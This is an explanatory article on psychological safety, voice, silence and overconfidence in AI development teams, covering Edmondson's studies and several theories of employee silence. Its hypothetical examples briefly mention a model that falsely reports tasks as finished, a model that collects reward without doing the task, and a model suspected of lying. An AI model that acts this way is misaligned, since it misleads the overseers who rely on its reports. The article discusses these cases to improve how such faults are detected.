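# Psychological safety and intellectual honesty in AI teams: how organisations get staff to flag risks and state uncertainty

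## What psychological safety and intellectual honesty mean in AI work

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, object or admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. Intellectual honesty means voicing disagreement, contrary evidence and doubt, including to leaders and experts. Both terms come from workplace research. The ideas matter to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) because one engineer or analyst is often the first to notice a warning sign about a model, and the company learns of it only if that person speaks up.

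At that point, someone who knows of a problem may stay silent, or someone may speak with more certainty than the evidence supports. The second failure doesn't require fear. For example, an evaluator on excellent terms with her manager can write "the model cannot do this" when she only knows that it failed in forty attempts.

### The basic terms

Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) gave the standard definition of psychological safety, a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". An interpersonal risk is the risk of looking ignorant, careless or difficult in front of colleagues. An engineer who tells her team that she mislabelled a batch of training data, and expects help fixing it, works in a psychologically safe team. *What happens to psychological safety when going remote?* (Tkalich, Smite and colleagues, 2022) divides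 the idea into four parts for software developers: it is safe to be honest, to make mistakes and to ask for help, and teammates value one another's work.

Voice is speaking up at work with an idea or a concern when silence is an option. Researcher Elizabeth Morrison's definition, which *Investigating voice in action teams* quotes, adds that voice is informal, discretionary and directed at people who might be able to act. A tester exercises voice when she adds, unasked, that a test was too easy, but not when she only files the results her job requires. Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm and includes most safety concerns. *Social Undermining and Promotive Voice* credits the distinction to Liang and colleagues.

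Silence means withholding a concern or doubt. It differs from saying little, since *Reading the Wind*, a paper on employee silence, points out that a person may simply have nothing to add. A reviewer is silent in this sense if she suspects that a test environment leaks onto the internet but lets the meeting move on without saying so. She may fear the consequences of speaking up, or she may be resigned. *I feel I have no voice*, a paper on hospital doctors in Ireland, calls the first kind of silence "quiescent" or "defensive" and the second "acquiescent". A promise not to punish anyone addresses the fear, but not the resignation, which comes from believing that speaking up will change nothing.

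An internal reporting channel is a formal way to raise a concern inside a company, either by name or anonymously. For example, an engineer who is worried about a skipped test might use a form to tell a board member. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. Retaliation is any harm done to a person at work because they raised a concern, from dismissal to being left out of the weekly meeting.

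In *Why Innovation Depends on Intellectual Honesty* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023), Jeff Dyer, Nathan Furr, Curtis Lefrandt and Taeya Howell describe intellectual honesty in teams as a culture whose members "proactively voice their ideas and disagreements in a rational and constructive way". For example, a researcher is being intellectually honest when she tells the head of the laboratory, who designed the new training method, that this week's results count against it.

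People are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right: P(true | stated confidence p) = p. If a well-calibrated analyst makes ten predictions about what a model will fail to do, each with 90% confidence, about nine should turn out true. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If one release in five runs into trouble, an analyst who gives every release a 20% chance of trouble is well calibrated but doesn't help the company tell which releases are riskier.

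An honest person says what she believes, but she is well calibrated only if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. An engineer who sincerely believes that a safeguard is unbreakable, and says so, is honest but may be badly calibrated, and psychological safety alone will not correct her overconfidence if she is.

### What psychological safety is not

In a Quartz excerpt from her book *The Fearless Organization*, Edmondson corrects a misreading of psychological safety by distinguishing it from trust. Trust is one person's attitude to a particular colleague or organisation, so an evaluator may trust her manager and distrust the head of product. Psychological safety belongs to the group, whose members tend to perceive it alike. Trust also concerns whether somebody will keep a promise later, while psychological safety concerns what happens immediately after someone asks an awkward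 question.

Psychological safety also does not mean comfort. Edmondson reports that companies complain to her about their own "nice" cultures, in which people are polite in the meeting and disagree afterwards in the hallway. She considers this a lack of candour. In a 2025 article summarised in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey acknowledge that a team may find its debates uncomfortable, and that a leader may hear an idea out and then reject it.

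Edmondson treats performance standards as a separate dimension from psychological safety. She calls high safety with low standards the comfort zone, low safety with high standards the anxiety zone, and high safety with high standards the learning zone. An AI team can forgive an engineer who reports a broken test and still insist that she fix it by Friday.

Psychological safety does not guarantee anyone's job, as Edmondson and Kerrissey say of layoffs. When a company closes a research group for lack of money, the group's members may have been safe to object until the last day. Closing the group because they objected is retaliation, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason was the real one.

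### Four kinds of team

Dyer and colleagues, who surveyed teams in more than 60 companies, describe four team cultures based on psychological safety and intellectual honesty: distressed (low on both), anxious (honest but unsafe), comfortable (safe but not very honest) and innovative (high on both). Their questionnaire has five questions on each quality. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine for laboratories, a total under 21 for either quality counts as low and one over 30 as high. Any other combination of scores indicates a fifth, "neutral" culture.

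Psychological safety and intellectual honesty may not be separate dimensions. Edmondson says that psychological safety "is about candor", which would make a safe but dishonest team close to a contradiction. Her 1999 definition, however, concerns a belief, and people can believe that objecting is safe and still not object. The tension that Dyer and colleagues describe arises largely from the social cohesion that they think safety promotes. Edmondson's paper, in a passage reprinted by Ministry of Testing, distinguishes safety from cohesiveness because cohesive groups can lose their willingness to disagree. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The questionnaires also overlap. One sample question for honesty asks whether members are welcome to raise "problems and tough issues", and Tkalich and colleagues use almost the same phrase to describe safety. Treating the two as separate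 dimensions is still useful for distinguishing meetings whose minutes look alike.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday. An evaluator has seen that in 3 of 40 trial runs, the model reported a task as finished when it was not. She cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or her test.

In a distressed team she keeps this to herself, because the head of the project attacked the last person who asked for a delay. A colleague who noticed something similar during training keeps quiet for the same reason. The slide reads "no significant issues". INSEAD Knowledge's *Intellectual Honesty Is Critical for Innovation*, Furr's shorter account of the scheme, gives Nokia in the late 2000s as the model case of a distressed team. Employees there were afraid to report that the company's phone strategy was failing.

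In an anxious team, she speaks up and someone calls her test amateurish. Dyer and colleagues distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which leaves people feeling rejected. Here task conflict has become relationship conflict. She may now defend her three runs with more certainty than they deserve, because saying "I don't know" would sound like conceding. The colleague with a half-formed doubt waits until he can prove it, which may be after Tuesday. People in such a meeting raise objections but may leave out how uncertain they are.

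In a comfortable team, she says nothing even though her colleagues would have listened kindly. People in such teams say that open conflict would hurt morale, that they do not care enough about the mission to cause trouble, or that they doubt leaders will respond. The last reason, futility, makes a comfortable team easy to misread, because a manager who asks whether anyone is afraid to speak will get a truthful no.

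In an innovative team, she reports the three runs and adds that she thinks there is a 60% chance that the model has a real fault. Somebody asks what would settle the question, and she gets two days for more runs. The release may still go ahead. Dyer and colleagues admire Amazon's rule that leaders must disagree openly and then unite behind the decision. In their main example, the debate over the Kindle e-reader, the objector lost. The rule suits a product that may flop, but it fits less well when the person overruled still believes that the launch will hurt someone. She then needs a way to take her concern beyond the meeting. Dyer and colleagues were looking for the teams that innovate best, so a team they call innovative is not necessarily safe.

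### Where doubts arise in a model's life

A launch meeting comes late in an AI project. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters for AI, lists the usual stages as data collection and cleaning, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, with feedback into new versions. A doubt can be raised or lost at any of these stages, in the launch decision, or in the published report on the model.

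**Training data and rewards.** A reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. The people who collect and label the data know where it has gaps, and the people who design the reward know how imperfectly it measures what the company wants. Sometimes neither group knows enough to spot a problem. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that using cost in this way had introduced it. A doubt is easy to act on at this stage, but having one often requires knowledge from outside the team.

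For days or weeks, only the engineers watching a training run see when something odd happens, such as a sudden jump in a score or a model finding a way to collect reward without doing the task. Stopping the run wastes expensive computing time. An engineer can raise a smaller doubt in code review, where colleagues comment in writing on a change before it takes effect.

**Evaluation.** Besides the results, evaluators know which tests they dropped, how long they had and how hard they tried to draw a dangerous ability out of the model. In its guidance on AI risk, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends separating those who build models from those who verify them. NIST's *Appendix A* adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate models should also be separate from those who run the tests. Separation guards against builders marking their own work, but it also means bad news has to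 pass between more groups. For outside evaluators, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the public should know how much access they had, whether the developer paid them and what it allowed them to disclose.

Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Senior managers apply it when they decide whether to launch a model. They know the schedule, the budget and the competition, but they usually see only a summary of the test results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes that senior management makes the major decisions on risk, while people several levels below create and observe that risk.

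A **system card** is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and limits. Its drafters collect text from many teams and know which caveats were dropped. Outsiders mostly cannot know, because, as *The California Report* notes, most information about developers' practices is what the developers chose to disclose. Overstated certainty does its widest damage in system cards, because a claim missing its caveat reaches both customers and regulators.

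Once a model is released, support staff, misuse analysts and on-call engineers see what users do with it, and journalists and academics outside the company may see it sooner. After a failure, a team may write a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes in the system rather than a culprit. Its findings have to reach the people who are by then choosing data for the next model.

### What makes AI work a hard setting

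Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news", constant rush and poor communication among the preconditions of disaster, and find them widespread across information technology. Several features of AI development add to the difficulty.

AI work can be dangerous without breaking any rule. *The California Report* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be clearly risky but not illegal. A nurse who reports a wrong dose can point to the prescription, but an engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing often has only her judgement, so colleagues can treat her concern as a difference of opinion.

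The measurements are also ambiguous. If a model fails to carry out a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Kroll and colleagues add that benchmark scores describe a component, whereas safety depends on the whole system in use, including the people around it. Someone with a concern can therefore offer only a probability when colleagues in a meeting want a yes or a no. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that staff may come across new risks by chance, so the person raising the concern may not be a tester.

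Competition to release models also makes doubts harder to raise. When rivals are close to launching similar models, raising a doubt amounts to asking for more time when the company has little to spare. Colleagues can reply that if their company waits, a less careful one will release first, and they may sincerely believe this. The team then has to weigh a worry about one model, which further tests might settle, against a guess about another company's plans, which tests can't settle.

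Secrecy limits who can check a concern. Confidentiality terms may stop an engineer from describing an unreleased model to an outside expert, and internal limits on sharing information may keep her from learning that another team has seen the same problem. She then has to decide alone whether her concern is serious. *The California Report* leaves non-disclosure agreements out of its analysis but calls them an essential consideration for any whistleblower policy.

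Pay can also discourage staff from raising concerns. Many technology companies pay part of a salary in shares or share options that the employee comes to own over several years. Someone who leaves or loses her job early may forfeit the rest, so a dispute with management can cost her far more than her salary. Her colleagues also know that a delayed launch may lower the value of their own holdings. Even without meaning to hide a concern, a person whose savings depend on a successful release may find the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous test more convincing and report it with sincere confidence.

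## Theories of why people keep quiet or overstate their certainty

An evaluator who suspects a fault in a model can treat the choice to speak as a calculation. Let q be the chance that the hazard is real, r the chance that a report changes anything, B the harm that the change would avoid, and c the cost to her of speaking up. She speaks if

q × r × B > c

B and c have to be in the same units, and B counts the harm only to the extent that she cares about it. Suppose q = 0.2, r = 0.1, B = 100 and c = 3. Speaking is then worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, which is less than c, so she keeps quiet. If r rises to 0.3, speaking is worth 6, and she speaks.

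The calculation is crude because it leaves out the harm of delaying a release over a hazard that turns out not to exist, and hardly anyone puts numbers on such a choice. But most theories of silence are claims about one of its quantities, or claims that people don't calculate at all.

### Fear and futility

Fear raises c and a sense of futility lowers r, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. In the example, the company could also get the evaluator to speak by cutting c from 3 to 1. But if she believes r is zero, speaking is worth nothing to her, and even the hour it takes to write up the concern is too much. If c is 25, she keeps quiet even when she is certain a report would lead to a fix, because the fix is worth only 20.

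Protection from retaliation lowers c. To raise r, somebody with authority has to act on reports, or staff will learn that reporting is pointless. An anonymous form lowers c but may also lower r, because nobody can ask an anonymous evaluator how she ran the test.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, 34 of whom recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. A quarter of the 40 gave futility as a reason, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. Milder fears were more common, with 30% worried about being labelled a "troublemaker" or similar, and 27.5% about damaging a relationship they relied on. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university, so these shares may not carry over to AI companies. Still, a promise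 that nobody will lose their job for raising a concern would not address the most common fears in this sample.

Milliken and colleagues describe a sequence, which they call speculative, that follows when someone is labelled a "troublemaker". Her coworkers stop trusting her and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get cooperation, her work suffers, and her credibility falls further. So speaking up today can raise c and lower r the next time. An engineer who expects this may leave several smaller problems unreported to save her credibility for a bigger one.

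The evaluator may also misjudge how much speaking up would harm her. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to an expected-utility calculation but think the comparison leaves out the role of emotion. Frightened people recall frightening examples more easily and so may overestimate the danger. If the actual harm from speaking is 1 and her fear makes it look like 3, the company already has the protections it needs, but she still stays quiet.

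A newer theory, from Sherf and colleagues, departs further from the calculation by treating voice and silence as separate behaviours. The reasoning, as Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar (2023) explain in *A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development*, is that people have one motivational system that moves them towards rewards and another that moves them away from harm. Voice belongs to the first, so it should depend mostly on whether people think they can make a difference, while silence belongs to the second and should depend mostly on psychological safety.

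One theory holds that voice (raising concerns) and silence (withholding them) can vary independently. An engineer can raise six concerns in a month and hide four others, while a colleague with no concerns does neither. Sherf and colleagues found support for the theory in a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar proposed testing it on software teams with a questionnaire.

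If the theory is right, making a team safer should mainly reduce the number of concerns people hide, and showing people that their reports have an effect should mainly increase the number they raise. A company that counts only the concerns it receives could then miss the ones its staff still withhold. In *Why People Don't Always Speak Up At Work*, Gaskell quotes researchers who suggest that organisations may need "a voice system and a silence system".

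### When several people know

Several people often know about the same hazard. If five people each have a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 80% if only one person knows.

The 33% figure assumes that the five people decide independently, which is optimistic. If they all take their cue from the same manager, and so speak or keep quiet together, the hazard goes unmentioned 80% of the time, the same as if only one person knew. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet said that colleagues also knew about the issue and felt uncomfortable raising it.

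People may also keep quiet because they expect a colleague to speak up. When r was 0.3, the evaluator would speak because the benefit to her was 6 and the downside was 3. Now suppose that four colleagues also know about the fault, that each will independently speak with probability 0.2, and that a second report adds nothing to the first. Her report matters only if all four keep quiet, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The benefit of speaking falls to 6 × 0.41, or about 2.5, which is less than 3, so she keeps quiet. This resembles the bystander effect, in which people fail to act in an emergency because they assume that someone else will. Naming one person who must report a given kind of fault should help, even if nothing else about the team changes.

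Silence can also mislead members of a group about what the others think. In pluralistic ignorance, they privately hold one view and wrongly think that the others hold a different one, because everyone behaves as if they did. EBSCO's *Pluralistic ignorance* traces the idea to the psychologists Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz in 1931. In the best-known example, Prentice and Miller (1993) found that students thought they were less comfortable with campus drinking than their peers were, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Pluralistic ignorance*. In one of their studies, male students' attitudes moved towards the supposed norm over a semester, while female students' attitudes did not.

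People can make this error by reasoning sensibly from a mistaken assumption. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that her four colleagues share her doubt, and that either all of them do or none does. Nobody says anything. If she knows that a worried colleague speaks up only 20% of the time, the chance of four worried colleagues all keeping quiet is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so she should lower her estimate to 0.41 / (0.41 + 1), or about 29%. But if she wrongly assumes that a worried colleague would speak up 70% of the time, that chance is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, and her estimate falls below 1%. She concludes that she is alone and may start to wonder whether she misread the test. Her colleagues may be drawing the same conclusion from her silence.

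If this is the cause, showing people what their colleagues privately think should help. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance*, had first-year students discuss how they misjudged one another's comfort with drinking. Months later, these students reported drinking less than students who had discussed individual decisions about alcohol. The equivalent in an AI company would be an anonymous poll before a launch meeting, with the results shown to everyone. The poll should reveal more doubt than people expected, and some of them should then speak up.

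It would do less for the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, because most of them had already discussed the concern with their coworkers and knew they shared it, but still hadn't told the boss.

### Organisational silence

Morrison and Milliken's theory of organisational silence, published in 2000, describes how most of a workforce can come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. *Sounds of Silence* starts with the people at the top. Managers dislike negative feedback, and they find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also assume, without saying so, that employees look after themselves first, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health.

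Managers who think this way keep decision-making to themselves, set up few channels for upward communication and react badly to unwelcome news. When employees object to a change, these managers may attribute the objection to self-interest or misunderstanding. Employees notice this, discuss it and come to agree that speaking up is risky or not worth the effort. Some become less committed to the company. Managers then see disengaged staff, which seems to confirm their original assumptions. They may also take the silence for consensus.

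The shared conclusion can be wrong. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may infer that she was passed over because she dissented, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. Staff at an AI company could therefore believe that it punishes objections when it has never punished anyone for objecting, although they could just as well be right.

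If the theory is right, silence should be more common in companies with many layers of management, a long-standing top team, or executives who differ from their staff in background. Reforms inside one team should achieve little while executives still treat bad news as disloyalty. The theory also implies that close-knit teams can be especially silent. People who are alike, stay for years and depend on one another's work talk more, so they settle more easily on a common view of management.

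Morrison and Milliken recommend that leaders seek out honest feedback and reward people who bring sensitive information. They suggest bringing in new top managers where silence is already entrenched. Their evidence for the theory is mostly indirect, drawn from earlier research on feedback and group decisions. They also cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. That figure fits the theory but doesn't show why so few supervisors thought so.

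### Rules people bring with them

Some managers sincerely ask for opinions and still get silence, as Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* points out. One explanation, from Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), is that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, and apply them without considering the specific situation. The researchers found such beliefs in interviews at a large corporation, where the beliefs made staff reluctant to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. In later surveys, the beliefs helped explain silence that other known influences did not account for.

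Detert and Edmondson identified five of these beliefs, which Agility Visual, a website on workplace agility, lists with sample thoughts:

- Whoever helped to create a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- People shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- It is wrong to embarrass the boss in front of the group by speaking without warning.
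- Speaking up harms one's career.

The origin of these beliefs affects how to change them. According to *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), employees internalise them over time from their dealings with authority. An engineer may therefore join an AI company with rules she learned at a previous employer or at school, and follow them even under a manager who would welcome her doubts.

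This theory implies slower change than the calculation does. If people calculated, they should speak up more as soon as c falls or r rises, whereas if they follow implicit rules, a new policy should have little effect at first. Two people in the same team with the same manager should also differ in how readily they speak up, depending on their past. To change this, a manager would have to contradict a specific rule, for example by asking in a meeting for worries that nobody can yet support with data. A general invitation to speak freely leaves the rules in place, because people who hold them consider silence good manners.

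The rule that people need solid data before they speak up is probably the most damaging in AI work, where early warnings tend to be ambiguous. It can make one person wait and another overstate her evidence. Both also happen in anxious teams, but the rule can have these effects even if the current manager has done nothing to cause them.

### Why people overstate their certainty

By the same calculation, a person with a real concern also has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that managers act on 10% of reports that begin "there may be a problem" and on 30% of those that begin "there is a problem". With the numbers used earlier, an honest report is worth 2 to her, which is less than the 3 she loses by reporting, while a report that overstates the evidence is worth 6. An evaluator who wants to prevent harm may therefore overstate her case. Managers who want to hear about risks with a 20% probability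 have to act on some of the reports that describe them that way.

A more general explanation is that confidence brings status. Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy argued this in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), which reports six studies. People who overrated their own abilities appeared more competent to others and gained higher standing in their groups. People who wanted status more were also more overconfident, including when the researchers had experimentally increased that desire.

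These people mostly believed what they were saying, so status can reward sincere overconfidence. The theory applies imperfectly to AI evaluation because it concerns people who think they are better than others, whereas an evaluator's typical error is to be too sure of a claim about a model. Someone can be modest about her talents and still put 95% on a claim that deserves 70%.

A small calculation shows when overstating pays. Let p be an evaluator's honest confidence that a safeguard works, g the standing she gains by sounding certain, d the chance that anyone traces an error back to her, and k what she loses if they do. She comes out ahead by claiming certainty if

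g > (1 − p) × d × k

With p = 0.7, d = 0.1 and k = 20, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6, so a gain of 1 is enough to make overstating worthwhile. If the company records and checks her forecasts, and d rises to 0.8, the expected loss is 4.8 and overstating is no longer worthwhile. The incentive can work even if she doesn't reason this way, because companies may promote the people who sound sure and stop listening to the others.

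If status is the main cause, overconfidence should be greatest where people compete for standing and rarely find out who was right. Tracking whose claims prove right should reduce it, provided that colleagues think less of people whose confident claims fail. Experiments on confident advisers are relevant to that condition. People can also become sincerely overconfident without seeking status. In what accident researchers call normalisation of deviance, people get used to a warning sign because nothing bad has happened yet, and their estimate of q falls.

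### The argument from power

The theories so far mostly concern what people believe or feel. A rival view is that the main obstacle is who has the right to decide. Suppose the evaluator's team is psychologically safe, candid and well calibrated, and everyone in it thinks the model needs another month of tests. The head of product, who is not in the team, sets the launch date and keeps to it. On this view, r is low because the people who know about the hazard have no say over the launch, and c is high because the executives they would contradict control their pay and assignments, so better team meetings would change neither.

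The interviews by Milliken and colleagues give this view some support. Of the 40 interviewees, 32.5% mentioned personal characteristics such as their lack of experience, tenure or rank, and no single fear came up as often. They also cite the psychologist Leon Festinger, who observed in 1950 that hierarchy by itself restrains criticism from below. They add that junior employees may expect worse consequences from speaking up because they have little power, which would make low psychological safety partly a result of low rank.

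The disagreement can be hard to see because "voice" has more than one definition. Besides the usual one, Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar cite a definition in which voice means that staff have a say, and possibly some influence, in matters that affect their work and the interests of managers and owners. By that definition, evaluators who have no way to give input on the launch decision have little voice, even if they talk freely to one another.

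Defenders of the psychological theories can reply that people of the same rank behave differently under different managers. *The Bridge*, a review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes leadership as possibly one of the best-supported influences on whether people speak up, and reports that they speak up less under hostile supervisors. Defenders can add that an executive with the power to stop a launch needs someone to tell her about the hazard. A formal right to halt a release is also of little use if colleagues shun anyone who uses it.

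This reply is convincing about whether people speak but weaker on what happens afterwards, which is the main concern of the argument from power. The evidence on managers may also partly reflect power, because a manager who seems open may also have superiors who let her change things. Staff would then be responding to her authority as much as to her manner.

How much power affects whether people speak up probably depends on who makes the decision. If an engineer has mislabelled a batch of training data, her teammates can probably fix it, and whether she feels safe telling them could determine whether she does. If she thinks the release should wait, the decision belongs to someone several levels up, and her team's climate has much less effect on whether she says so.

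Comparing teams could show whether power or climate is the main obstacle. If it is power, then among teams that feel equally safe, those whose evaluators can block a release should get more hazards fixed. Making a team feel safer without changing its rights should produce more reports but few extra fixes. If it is climate, frightened evaluators can be expected not to use their right to block a release. It therefore matters whether AI staff who say in interviews that their concerns were ignored blame their own team or the people above it.

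## Surveys and field studies of teams

To test theories of silence on real teams, researchers need to tell safe teams from unsafe ones. Most do this by asking the members, usually starting with the questionnaire that Edmondson published in 1999.

### How researchers measure psychological safety

Each team member rates seven statements from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). In paraphrase, they are:

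- The team often holds mistakes against the people who make them.
- Members can bring up problems and difficult issues.
- People in the team sometimes reject others for being different.
- Taking a risk in the team is safe.
- Asking teammates for help is difficult.
- Nobody in the team would undermine my efforts on purpose.
- My teammates value and use my particular skills.

Agreeing with the statements about mistakes, rejection or difficulty getting help indicates lower psychological safety, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 8, turning a 2 into a 6. A member's score is the average of the seven answers, and the team's score is the average of its members' scores. Edmondson's 51 teams averaged 5.25, with a standard deviation of about 1.

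A team average means little unless teammates agree with one another more than they agree with people in other teams. Researchers check this with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if teammates agree no more than people in different teams do, and 1 if everyone in a team gives the same score while the teams differ. Edmondson found 0.39 for psychological safety, against 0.03 for how much people's own work motivated them. So safety behaved like a property of teams in her data, although about 61% of the variation was between people in the same team.

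Averages from small teams are also noisy. A standard formula for the reliability of an average of k people's scores is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). With an ICC of 0.39, reliability is about 0.84 for eight people and 0.66 for three. If an AI company ranks its three-person evaluation groups by their average scores, the ranking will partly reflect chance.

A team average can also hide a member who feels unsafe. If five members score 6 and the sixth scores 2, the average is 5.3, slightly above the mean in Edmondson's study, yet the sixth may be the evaluator who has found a fault. Center for Creative Leadership's *Psychologically Safe for Some, but Not All?* (2022) examines what happens to a team when its members do not perceive the same degree of safety. Researchers may treat such disagreement as noise or as information, depending on what they think the score represents. *Data Aggregation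 in Team Research* (2025) distinguishes "reflective" team properties from "formative" ones. Roughly, members' answers reflect a shared condition when the property is reflective, and jointly make up the team's score when it is formative. Edmondson defines psychological safety as a shared belief, which requires agreement among members. A company looking for suppressed warnings should probably look at its lowest individual scores as well.

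The seven statements don't cover whether speaking up changes anything, so a team that has given up on change can still score well. They also don't cover how sure people are of their claims.

### The hospital study and the reporting paradox

In an earlier study of drug errors in hospitals, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson expected better-led units to make fewer errors. She compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and the rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

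Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and it was the same for ratings of the unit's working relationships. The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, so harder cases did not explain it.

Edmondson thought it more likely that the well-led units hid fewer errors than that they made more, and the way the errors came to light supports her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because staff had volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart reviewers also found. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with the survey ratings.

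A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there said she was made to feel like a misbehaving two-year-old after an error. Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

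The evidence is still thin. With eight units, one or two can change a correlation substantially. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated 0.55 with error rates, which was not significant at the threshold Edmondson used. She also accepted that she could not separate errors made from errors detected in her data. Whether the open units were safer for patients remained speculation.

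Counts of reported errors can mislead managers about both how many errors a team makes and how candid it is. Suppose one AI team makes 20 errors in a quarter and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. Management sees 16 reports from the first team and 9 from the second, so the second team looks better. But a high count does not prove candour, because a team that makes 40 errors and reports 40% of them also shows 16.

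The number of reported errors can rise while a team improves. If the quiet team cuts its errors from 30 to 24 and begins to report 60% of them, its reported errors rise from 9 to about 14. A manager whose bonus depends on few reported incidents would be better off if nothing changed.

A company can partly get round this by looking for errors itself. Suppose auditors recheck a random sample of the quiet team's work, find 10 errors, and learn that staff had already reported 3. The team's reporting rate is then about 30%, so its 9 reports imply roughly 9 / 0.3 = 30 errors. If auditors and staff tend to notice the same obvious errors, the estimated reporting rate is too high and the true number of errors is above 30. The method works for mislabelled data or logged test runs, but much less well for doubts that an evaluator keeps to herself, because they leave nothing for an auditor to find.

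### Learning in 51 work teams

For her 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams included sales, production, management and product development teams. She also asked managers outside each team who received its work to rate the team, and 135 replied.

Her main outcome was what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. Its correlation with psychological safety depended heavily on who did the rating:

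| Outcome | Rated by the team | Rated by outside managers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning behaviour | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Performance | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For learning behaviour, that share falls from 64% to 36% when outsiders do the rating. People who are happy with their team may rate everything about it highly, which inflates the correlations in the team's column. Outsiders see less of what a team does, so their ratings are noisier and may understate the link. Their ratings of learning and performance correlated 0.81, which suggests that they hardly distinguished between the two. Still, the correlation of 0.47 with outsiders' ratings of performance is more convincing than any correlation in the team's column.

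Edmondson argued that psychological safety leads to learning, which leads to better performance. Her regressions are consistent with this. Safety predicted outsiders' ratings of performance when it was the only predictor. When she added learning behaviour, learning was a significant predictor and safety no longer was.

She also tested whether members' belief in their team's ability to do its job helped to predict learning after accounting for safety. It did when outsiders rated the team's learning, but not when the team rated its own. This belief is the study's nearest measure of futility, the sense that speaking up won't change anything, but it is not a close one, because an evaluation team can be sure of its own skill and equally sure that the head of product will ignore its results.

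The study has some bearing on the argument from power. Teams with better information, resources and rewards felt safer, so conditions set from above do appear to matter. But Edmondson found three publications teams with the same design and resources and very different safety scores (3.9, 5.0 and 5.9), which resources alone can't explain. A member of the lowest-scoring team said the leader did not want to know when things were going badly. The comparison doesn't show whether a team would get more done if it had the right to stop a product.

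Another of her cases is closer to intellectual honesty. Members of a team that stained furniture parts wanted second opinions on possible flaws, so they showed parts to outsiders without saying what worried them. An evaluator could show a colleague a model's output in the same way. Telling him first that she suspects the model of lying would make it harder for him to give an independent opinion.

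### Larger samples

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) offers a broader base for general claims than one furniture company. It combined 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. It examined possible causes of psychological safety, including good relations with leaders, clear roles, autonomy and support from colleagues, and possible effects such as learning, information sharing, engagement and task performance. The data supported most of the expected links, though ScienceForWork, which appraises management research for practitioners, notes that many were only moderate in strength.

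Frazier and colleagues also considered personality. People who habitually take the initiative may feel safe even where others would not, so a psychological safety score partly reflects the personality of the person answering the questionnaire. This fits the theory that people carry rules about speaking up from earlier jobs. A company could therefore raise its average score by hiring bolder people, without changing how anyone treats bad news.

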